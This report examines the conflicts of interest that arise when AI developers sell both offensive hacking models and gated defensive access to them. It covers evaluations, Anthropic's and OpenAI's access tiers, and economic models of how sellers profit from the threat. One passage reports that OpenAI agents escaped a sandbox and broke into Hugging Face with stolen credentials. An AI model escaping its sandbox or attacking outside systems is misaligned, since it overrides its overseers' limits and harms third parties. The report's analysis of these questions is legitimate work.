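# Conflicts of interest when one firm sells both offensive AI capability and the defense against it

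## Why the same model serves attackers and defenders

Some AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now sell models that can find weaknesses in software and use them to break in. They also sell these models as a means of protection, and they choose which customers may use the strongest versions. Each company therefore has a large say in how seriously others take a threat and who gets protection from it first, and it has a financial interest in both.

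A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow. An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has no fix for yet, usually because it does not know of the flaw. A patch is a fix for a vulnerability. Anything useful for both attack and defense is dual-use.

Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis of Anthropic's release decisions. One reason is probably that writing an exploit has required experts and taken them a long time. AI has changed this part of the work most.

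### One flaw, two paths

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attack a range of current, off-the-shelf products with no planted weaknesses. In one case from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found a memory-corruption flaw, which makes a program damage its own working memory, in a widely used open-source database. It then built an exploit that ran commands on the server with the database's privileges. The flaw was in several release lines, including the newest, and an attacker who could reach an affected server over the network could have read its data.

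Attackers and defenders do the same work until they have a working exploit. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the economist Thomas Mosk describes this work. The model looks through the code for likely weak points, checks whether each guess is right, and then writes up what it found, along with an exploit that works. A defender wants that exploit nearly as much as an attacker does, because without it the flaw is only a suspicion, and a maintainer with hundreds of suspicions in the queue has no good way to tell which are serious.

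From here the attacker needs only a target that runs the database and a way to reach it. The defender still has most of the work to do. Someone has to tell the maintainers privately. The maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write a patch that doesn't break anything that depends on the old behavior, test it on each release line and release it. Then every organization that runs the database has to install it. Irregular is disclosing its findings to the parties concerned, and it left out the technical details because deployed systems may still contain the flaws.

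Much of the delay in fixing a flaw comes after the patch is released, because installing it can take weeks to months, according to Just Security. Mosk cites an estimate that even flaws known to be under attack stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34. Publishing a flaw also carries a risk, since attackers can read the announcement. Mosk points to earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. An organization that is slow to install a patch may therefore be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw.

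AI also speeds up these later steps to some extent, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for why it helps less there. Automated tools do well when success is easy to recognize, as it is in an attack, where the exploit either works or fails. Defensive work often has no such clear sign of success. It also happens on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the network it was supposed to protect. Chismon wrote that a company's board may see little difference between that and a real attack. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it.

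Meanwhile, the backlog of patches to deploy is growing. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the research and found AI systems that could write patches but no work on using AI to deploy them. In September 2026, Chismon still considered safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem.

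Either attackers or defenders could benefit more from the same model in the long run. Once everyone has installed a patch, attackers can no longer use the flaw it fixes, and a software maker can search its code for flaws before release, when no attacker has seen it. Guo and colleagues expected attackers to gain more in the short term but thought a coordinated effort could later give defenders the advantage.

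### Why the two uses are hard to separate

It is difficult to train a model that only defends, because hacking ability can come from general skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its first access program for defenders, attributes the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview to general strength in coding and reasoning. Mosk likewise writes that Anthropic did not train the model to hack.

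Outside measurements fit this account, though they cannot prove it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For ordinary software engineering, AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research nonprofit. We would expect two skills with a common root to grow at similar speeds. The gains also appeared at more than one company, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relays AISI's view that they extend beyond a single family of models.

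Offensive and defensive ability do not always come together. Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, was good at finding and fixing flaws but almost useless at exploiting them. Anthropic reported that it turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A developer could have sold that model to defenders with little worry about helping attackers. But Anthropic published the comparison with Mythos Preview a month after describing Opus 4.6 in those terms, and by then the gap had closed. A developer that keeps improving a model's coding ability should not count on it staying much better at defense than at offense.

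A developer can add blocks, which detect and refuse dangerous requests. But a request to write an exploit for a database looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender sends it. When Anthropic announced new safeguards in April 2026, it promised that security professionals whose legitimate work was affected would be able to apply for relief. A developer that cannot tell harmful requests from legitimate ones ends up using gated access, which means offering a model, or a version with fewer blocks, only to users it has vetted.

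Sorting customers works only for as long as attackers have nowhere else to go. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen attackers take software built for red teaming (mock attacks that a company orders on itself) and run it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access. The weaknesses they exploited were old ones. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

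### How strong the capability is

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and held it back from general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it had a 73 percent success rate on expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden item. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

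Such exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

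The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that many early comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, so the models looked more alike than they were. ExploitBench, a newer test, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into an exploit. Mosk, using figures from OpenAI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5.

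The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives ExploitBench results on another scale, which runs to 16. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. The gap was wider at the highest level, where the attacker can run any command on the target. Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 reached it on two. Mythos Preview's lead was much narrower on *ExploitGym*, a set of 898 cases from real software, where it produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. Both models failed on more than four fifths of those cases.

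AISI cautioned that the simulated network in its April tests had no defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. So AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

A partial answer for newer models came on December 1, 2026. AISI had built Zero Energy, a harder network than the one in April, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that a set-up error and the lack of a security team watching the network made the model's task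 easier.

Irregular's results suggest that the missing defenses matter. On its set of 226 challenges against real products, GPT-6 Astra solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51, which is almost no improvement. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular worked with OpenAI on these tests, so its findings are slightly weaker as independent evidence than AISI's.

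AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards off. The scores therefore measure the capability available to the developer, and are only weak evidence of what the public can do with the released version. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the results cannot be used to compare them directly with Anthropic's current models.

### Four roles in one firm

A conflict of interest exists when someone has a secondary interest that could bias a judgment others rely on. For example, a surgeon who advises patients on whether to have an operation has a conflict if she also earns a fee for operating. Her advice may be excellent, but the conflict remains because the fee gives her a reason to recommend surgery and the patient cannot easily check the advice.

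A surgeon can have a conflict of interest even with a spotless record. Wrongdoing requires a further act, such as recommending an operation the surgeon knows to be useless. Ordinary profit-seeking is also different from a conflict of interest. A baker wants to sell more bread, but customers don't rely on the baker to tell them whether they need bread.

A developer of this kind has four roles, and Anthropic's April announcement shows all of them. Anthropic is the maker of the capability, since it trained the model. It acted as judge of the danger when it concluded that the fallout from the spread of such models "could be severe" and decided not to release this one generally. It acted as gatekeeper when it picked the launch partners and more than 40 further organizations. It is also a seller of protection, since participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125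 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out.

People outside the firm rely on its judgment in two of these roles, assessing the model's danger and deciding who gets access. Mosk notes that the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model's risks. According to Just Security, European governments have asked why a private American company is making access decisions that bear on their national security. The other two roles, making the model and selling protection, bring in money. Each pairing of a judgment with a source of money is a conflict of interest.

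| | Interest as maker | Interest as seller of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the danger | A low estimate allows an earlier and wider release | A high estimate raises demand for protection |
| Keeping the gate | Every customer admitted brings revenue, and strict vetting turns some away | Admitting partners and shutting out rival security vendors helps sales |

The remaining two pairs are less troubling. Many public agencies both judge danger and control access. A drug regulator, for example, assesses a medicine and decides whether anyone may sell it. Making a capability and selling protection against it is, by itself, ordinary profit-seeking. It gives the firm a reason to welcome a more dangerous world, which is a concern, but it becomes a conflict of interest only when the firm also tells others how worried they should be.

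A developer that judges the danger of its own model has incentives both to overstate it and to play it down. Nobody can tell from the developer's roles alone which it will do, and the answer may change with what the firm is selling at the time. Tests by AISI and its American counterpart reduce the problem, because others no longer have to rely only on the developer's word for what a model can do. Decisions about who gets access have had less outside checking, and Just Security complained that Anthropic's program "leaves too much to individual companies' judgment."

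## How the access programs work

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a gated access program for their strongest hacking models. Applicants explain who they are and what they want to do, the company checks this information, and approved applicants get a stronger model, fewer blocks, or both. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this "selective access" as a way for the companies to control the models while still selling them.

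A developer can block requests by running a classifier, a separate program that screens them, or by training the model itself to refuse. An access program may switch off the classifier but leave the trained refusals in place, so the model may still refuse to do what approved users need.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026 with twelve named partners, counting itself. The other eleven were three cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), two security vendors (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also joined. Anthropic's announcement invited only maintainers of open-source software to apply for access, through a separate program.

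Members could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and for penetration testing, which is an authorized attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so members if split evenly. After that, members would pay for what they used. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since they pay for its own service. A member that builds its security work around the model while it is free also has a reason to keep paying for it later.

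On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose them mainly by how severe an attack on their code would be. For most members, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

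Glasswing now had about 200 members. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind. The program therefore reached well under one percent of the defenders Anthropic expected to need such tools.

Anthropic also announced Claude Fable 5 in June, a version of its Mythos class of models for general use. Fable 5 blocks dual-use security work. The public could then use a close relative of the gated model, and what Anthropic kept for vetted users was mainly the version without those blocks. (A US export-control order suspended access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the successor of Mythos Preview, for a time.)

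Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the first version of its Cyber Verification Program, which it had promised security professionals in April. The program was free, had a single level, and covered only Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, which are less capable at hacking than Mythos. In a September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told the applicant that it had adjusted the safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described." The applicant's description of the work therefore mattered a good deal.

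### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic merged the two programs on October 6, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The new Cyber Verification Program has three access tiers. Each tier includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the tiers differ in which tasks the models will perform. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the current rules.

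**Defense Access** covers investigating break-ins, analyzing malicious software, and checking whether reported flaws are real. Security teams can apply, and so can individuals such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (outsiders whom software makers pay for reporting vulnerabilities). Individuals show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply a legal name, address and registration number and attest to basic account security. Anthropic aims to decide within two days and sets no default limit on the number of users.

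**Red Team Access** adds penetration testing and exploit development. Only organizations can apply, and each may have up to 75 users. They must attest to background checks, controls on outbound network traffic, and company-controlled devices. They must also show evidence of skill, which for an established testing firm could be, for example, a recognized accreditation or recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent redacted contract, test report or client reference. The program aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

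**Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. It allows up to 25 users. Applicants must prove they are authorized to test such systems and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant, and most infrastructure operators are directed to Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government and sets no target date.

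Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, without needing new approval for current models. Anthropic's choices of companies in April and June therefore still affect who has this access, while newcomers have to make a detailed case for it.

At every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also warns that classifiers may block work that a tier allows, because it is still tuning them.

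Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, and people at Anthropic may review requests that automated systems flag. Organizations that already have an exemption from data retention for Mythos or Fable can keep that exemption for internal use. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. The drawback of retention for a defender is that another company holds a record of its unpatched flaws.

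The program is open to customers on any paid plan. Pro subscribers must buy extra usage credits to run Mythos, while those on the larger Max and Ultra plans can spend up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable together.

By default, approval covers only an organization's own systems. This is awkward for penetration-testing firms, which are hired to attack other companies' systems. A firm with Red Team Access needs a second approval before its staff may use Claude on a client's network, and Anthropic wants a separate application for each service. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without approval.

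An applicant that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and keeps any lower tier that Anthropic granted. The help page describes no appeal. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives some reasons for refusal. An organization's main business may fall outside defense, or Anthropic may be unable to verify the organization. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel the organization to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

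These are sensible factors, but some require judgment, and a refused applicant can bring new evidence only to the company that refused it. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It decides both whether a customer has broken the policies and how to respond.

### OpenAI's program

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, two months before Glasswing. The company had begun screening for suspicious security work and wanted to spare legitimate users the resulting refusals. Teams that needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only program. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work.

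The program grew quickly, and in April OpenAI was extending it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse less security work. From the start, OpenAI admitted many more users than Glasswing did, but most of them got a less permissive model than OpenAI's selected partners did.

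By May 7 there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in some common web software. When OpenAI asked for a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a small vulnerable server to try it on. OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live target. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, took over a test system.

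The middle level, meant for most defenders, still blocked password theft, the spread of malware, and attacks on third-party systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber went only to defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview. OpenAI did not expect this first preview to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, because it had mainly trained the model to refuse less. A better version followed, and CyberMaterial reports that OpenAI first offered it to about 30 partners.

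In August, OpenAI reorganized the program under its security brand, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models with fewer blocks, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work. The difference between them is larger than the names suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws together into one attack:

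- GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards: 1.5 percent
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0 percent
- GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red: 57.3 percent
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red: 95.0 percent

Blue made almost no difference in this test because it removed only the screening OpenAI runs outside the model, and the model itself still refused. OpenAI chose the requests, and the test is weak evidence about routine defensive work, which is what Blue is for. But it shows that Blue gives very little help to a defender who needs to prove that a serious attack would work.

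OpenAI has since tightened the rules for its newer general models. According to its current overview, Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, they get fewer refusals only if their organization also has approval for Red. Blue membership does not reduce refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

The strongest of the specialized models is GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. Every Red organization can use the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red.

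Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check, and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that makes a stolen password useless on its own. Organizations describe their security work and the tasks they need help with. OpenAI warns that neither completing these steps nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval. It weighs identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem," though applicants can't find out in advance how it will judge that ability.

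OpenAI monitors how members use Daybreak. Approval does not exempt them from data retention, and they must arrange any exemption separately. Members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they may not resell access or build it into anything their own customers use. Companies that want to do either must go through a partner program.

A user who is blocked by mistake can send the details to OpenAI's support staff. The overview describes no similar option for an organization whose application OpenAI has rejected.

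GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a page in a software directory. That is a fifth less than the $25 and $125 Anthropic announced for Mythos Preview. Many customers pay less. OpenAI approves every verified government body for Blue at half price but charges them the standard price for Red.

The largest discount came on September 3, when OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, mainly for essential services with small budgets. It aimed to have customers use it all within six months. By September 3, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces (shared company accounts). Glasswing had about 200 members in June, but the two numbers are hard to compare because many of OpenAI's 2,000 may have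 only Blue.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon as sales channels

Google and Microsoft were among Glasswing's launch partners, and they also distribute Anthropic's models. Customers can use all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models. They link their cloud account to Anthropic's portal and apply there, and Anthropic decides whether to approve them. On one of Google's services, customers must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Mythos becomes available about five business days after approval.

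When a customer buys through a larger cloud company, that company handles the sale and runs the service, but Anthropic still vets the customer and decides whether they qualify.

Amazon sells access to both developers' models through its Bedrock service. Anthropic's program is mostly closed there because Bedrock does not yet support human review of flagged requests. By contrast, OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber to eligible AWS customers through Daybreak Red on December 1 (OpenAI, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026), eligible customers in essential services can each get $50,000 in credits, up to a total of $25 million. The credits expire on March 31, 2027.

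### Output-only access

Vetting is slow, and a developer can sometimes avoid it by offering output-only access. The customer receives a result, such as a list of flaws or a patch, but cannot prompt the model directly.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues for offering the model through products that each do one fixed task. Anthropic thinks the greatest risk comes from a malicious user who can steer the model toward harm over the course of a conversation, and a fixed task takes away most of that freedom. Someone using a patching tool, for example, can get a suggested patch but has no place to type a request for an exploit.

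Anthropic's own example is Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities. It first ran on publicly available models such as Claude Opus 4.8, but has used Mythos 5 since August 21. The customer selects a code repository and gets a list of findings, each with the type of flaw, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. To work on a fix interactively, the customer moves to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and uses whichever models it already has there. A person must approve every patch.

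This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. A list of flaws is useful to an attacker even without exploits. Claude Security is for scanning code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository. If a dishonest customer did this and Anthropic failed to notice, the customer would get a list of flaws affecting everyone else who runs that software. The customer would still have to write the exploit, which is harder than it sounds without a model that will help.

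Output-only access also gives the developer something new to sell. In August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could run Mythos scans without joining Glasswing, but only through Claude Security. Anthropic billed the scans as ordinary usage, with no extra fee. A company that could not get the model itself could still buy its findings, most obviously from Anthropic. The developer therefore has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep customers away from the model and sell them its output through its own product.

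The safety argument could still be sincere, since a developer with no interest in selling security products might well choose output-only access for the same reasons. But that developer could leave the products entirely to other companies, while Anthropic has chosen output-only access and also sells security products itself.

Security vendors can build on Mythos as well, if Anthropic allows it. It began working with partners on such products in August. The rules separate three arrangements:

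- **A managed service.** The vendor's staff use Claude for a client, who receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- **A constrained product.** The client uses a tool built on the model but can neither direct the model nor see its raw output.
- **An unconstrained product.** The client can, for instance, give the model instructions of its own.

In October, vendors could apply to offer managed services but could only express interest in offering constrained or unconstrained products. Anthropic has since begun accepting applications for constrained products at the Defense level, while unconstrained products remain closed. Claude Security had been running on Mythos 5 for more than six weeks before Anthropic opened these applications, although Anthropic's existing partners may not have had to wait. Applicants must also tell Anthropic what their product does, who uses it and how,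 even if it competes with Claude Security.

OpenAI, too, supplies companies that sell much the same thing it does. Its own product, Codex Security, looks for flaws, tests them in an isolated environment, and proposes patches for a person to review. In *Daybreak*, OpenAI advertises this product together with its models and partners as a single "cyber defense stack." By September, more than 35 products and services from other companies used Daybreak models. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, vendors can integrate a model into a product or operate it on the customer's behalf.

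### The programs in December 2026

In the table below, "alone" means that the company's published program rules give no outside party a say in the decision. The only shared decision is admission to Anthropic's Specialized Access, which the US government helps review.

| Decision | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations for all tiers, individuals for Defense only | Organizations for Blue and Red, individuals for Blue only | Each developer alone |
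| What applicants must show | Identity and account security, plus proof of skill for Red Team and proof of authority for Specialized | Identity, account security and intended use, with stronger checks for Red | Each developer alone |
| Whom to admit | Target of two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized | Case by case, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Each developer alone, except that Anthropic reviews Specialized with the US government |
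| Which model and safeguards | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet in every tier, with fewer blocks higher up | Fewer refusals on some general models with Blue and on more with Red, which also adds specialized models | Each developer alone |
| What stays blocked | Mass destruction, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference | Unauthorized or malicious activity | Each developer alone |
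| What to monitor and retain | Data retention and human review by default, with some exemptions | Monitoring, with no automatic exemption from retention | Each developer alone |
| What to charge | Any paid plan, with limits or extra charges for Mythos on individual plans | $20 and $100 per million tokens for GPT-6 Cyber, half price on Blue for governments, credits for some defenders | Each developer alone |
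| Who may build products on it | Managed services and Defense-level constrained products, after separate approval | Companies in the partner program | Each developer alone |
| What a refused applicant can do | Apply again after seven days, with no appeal described | No appeal described | Each developer alone |

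## How a developer can profit from the threat it warns about

A company that sells protection can earn more when its customers are in more danger. A simple model shows how much more it earns and who pays.

### What a buyer will pay

Suppose a break-in would cost a company an amount L, and a product lowers the chance of a break-in over the next year. A buyer who goes by average costs will pay at most

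L × (chance without the product − chance with it)

As an illustration, suppose a company faces a loss, L, of $10 million from a successful attack, and a security product cuts the yearly chance of one from 4 percent to 2 percent. The product is worth $200,000 a year to the company. If attackers then get better tools and the two chances rise to 10 percent and 4 percent, the product is worth $600,000 a year.

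| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in without the product | 4% | 10% |
| Chance with the product | 2% | 4% |
| Most the buyer will pay | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected loss that remains | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Buyer's total burden at that price | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

The buyer's burden grows by $600,000, of which $400,000 is revenue for the seller and $200,000 is extra expected damage. At the highest price it will accept, the buyer is no better off than if it had bought nothing, because a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million also costs $1 million on average.

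Most of the seller's gain comes from the larger threat. The product used to remove half the risk and now removes 60 percent. If it still removed only half, the buyer would pay up to $500,000. So $300,000 of the increase in the most the buyer would pay comes from the larger threat, and $100,000 comes from the better product.

A larger threat helps the seller only if it increases the amount of risk the product removes. If better attack tools had moved the chances to 10 percent without the product and 9 percent with it, the buyer would pay only $100,000, half as much as before.

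The buyer also has to rely on estimates of these chances, which may come from the seller. Suppose the true chances are still 4 and 2 percent, but the seller convinces the buyer that they are 10 and 4. The buyer will then pay up to $600,000, as it would if those estimates were true, for a product worth $200,000. At that price, its total expected cost is $800,000, twice what it would have been without the product.

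### The argument in four premises

So far the seller could be like a shop that sells umbrellas and profits from rain it did nothing to cause. The charge against AI developers goes further and needs four premises:

1. The developer's own release of a model adds to the threat.
2. Its protection product becomes more valuable as the threat grows.
3. It has enough market power to charge for that extra value.
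4. Liability, reputation and regulation cost it less than it gains.

If all four are true, the developer helps make the world more dangerous and makes more money as a result. This gives it a financial incentive to worry too little about the danger, whether or not anyone at the company acts on that incentive.

### Whether the developer adds to the threat

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted organizations, which kept the model away from most attackers, so the release probably added little to the threat directly. A general release adds more, and how much more depends on how well the developer blocks misuse.

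The usual reply is that rivals would soon release the same capability anyway, and there is good evidence for this. On May 13, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that a comparable model was already generally available. Attackers gained less than this suggests, since the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write exploits. But open models, which attackers can run without any blocks, are only months behind.

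If rivals are close behind, a release brings the threat forward instead of creating it. The developer then contributes less to the threat but can still make a lot of money from it. In the example above, a release that brings the more dangerous world forward by six months lets the seller charge each such customer up to $300,000 for those months instead of $100,000, a gain of up to $200,000. Defenders also lose six months in which they could have fixed their systems.

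A developer can justify releasing a model with offensive capabilities by arguing that its competitors will release one anyway. If every developer acts on this argument, each can truthfully say that its own release changed little, even though together they caused the whole increase in the threat. The argument is weakest for the company in the lead, which cannot know how soon the others will catch up and may be giving them a reason to hurry.

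A developer can also add to the threat without releasing anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The reply about rivals doesn't apply here, because no competitor's later release would have caused the July break-in.

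OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to want this break-in, but the incident shows that the first premise can be true of a model no customer has used.

### Whether protection becomes more valuable

Attackers adapt to the defenses they meet, so a product that works well today may work badly once they have studied it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this into a model of a contest in which an attacker and a defender each decide how much to invest in AI. The chance of a break-in is

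q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, and h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack. The defender's investment is d, s is how much useful information the defense has, and δ is the effectiveness of each unit of defense. When the attacker invests more, h rises and δ falls. Bono calls this fall in δ the adversarial discount.

We can put the earlier example into this formula. For the unprotected chance to rise from 4 to 10 percent, h has to go from 1 to about 2.7. The results for the same $10 million company are:

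| What happens to the product | Chance with the product | Most the buyer will pay |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes 60 percent more effective | 4.0% | $600,000 |
| It stays as effective as before | 5.2% | $484,000 |
| It loses half its effectiveness | 6.8% | $319,000 |
| It loses 73 percent of its effectiveness | 8.0% | $200,000 |

The seller therefore gains from the larger threat unless attackers reduce the product's effectiveness by almost three quarters. The threshold would change with different starting numbers, but the second premise can hold even if the product doesn't keep up perfectly. An AI developer is also well placed to reach the top row, because the improvement that makes its model better at attack may make its product better.

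Bono also finds that spending on defense can encourage attackers to spend more, because there is now more defense worth getting around. Attackers eventually give up if they can erode defenses only slowly, but if they can erode them quickly, both sides end up spending heavily and continue to do so. Bono's model doesn't include a seller, but a company that supplies the defenders would profit from that heavy spending.

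The gain may not last, however. Schneier notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them, so nobody will need to pay to find those flaws again. He expects defenders to come out ahead in the long run. If he is right, the threat will eventually shrink, and buyers may be willing to pay less for protection.

### Whether the developer can charge for it

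If several sellers offered equally good products, competition would push the price down towards their costs. Suppose the product costs $50,000 a year to provide and competition holds the price there. The buyer then pays $50,000 both before and after the threat grows. Its total cost still rises from $250,000 to $450,000, but the whole increase is expected damage.

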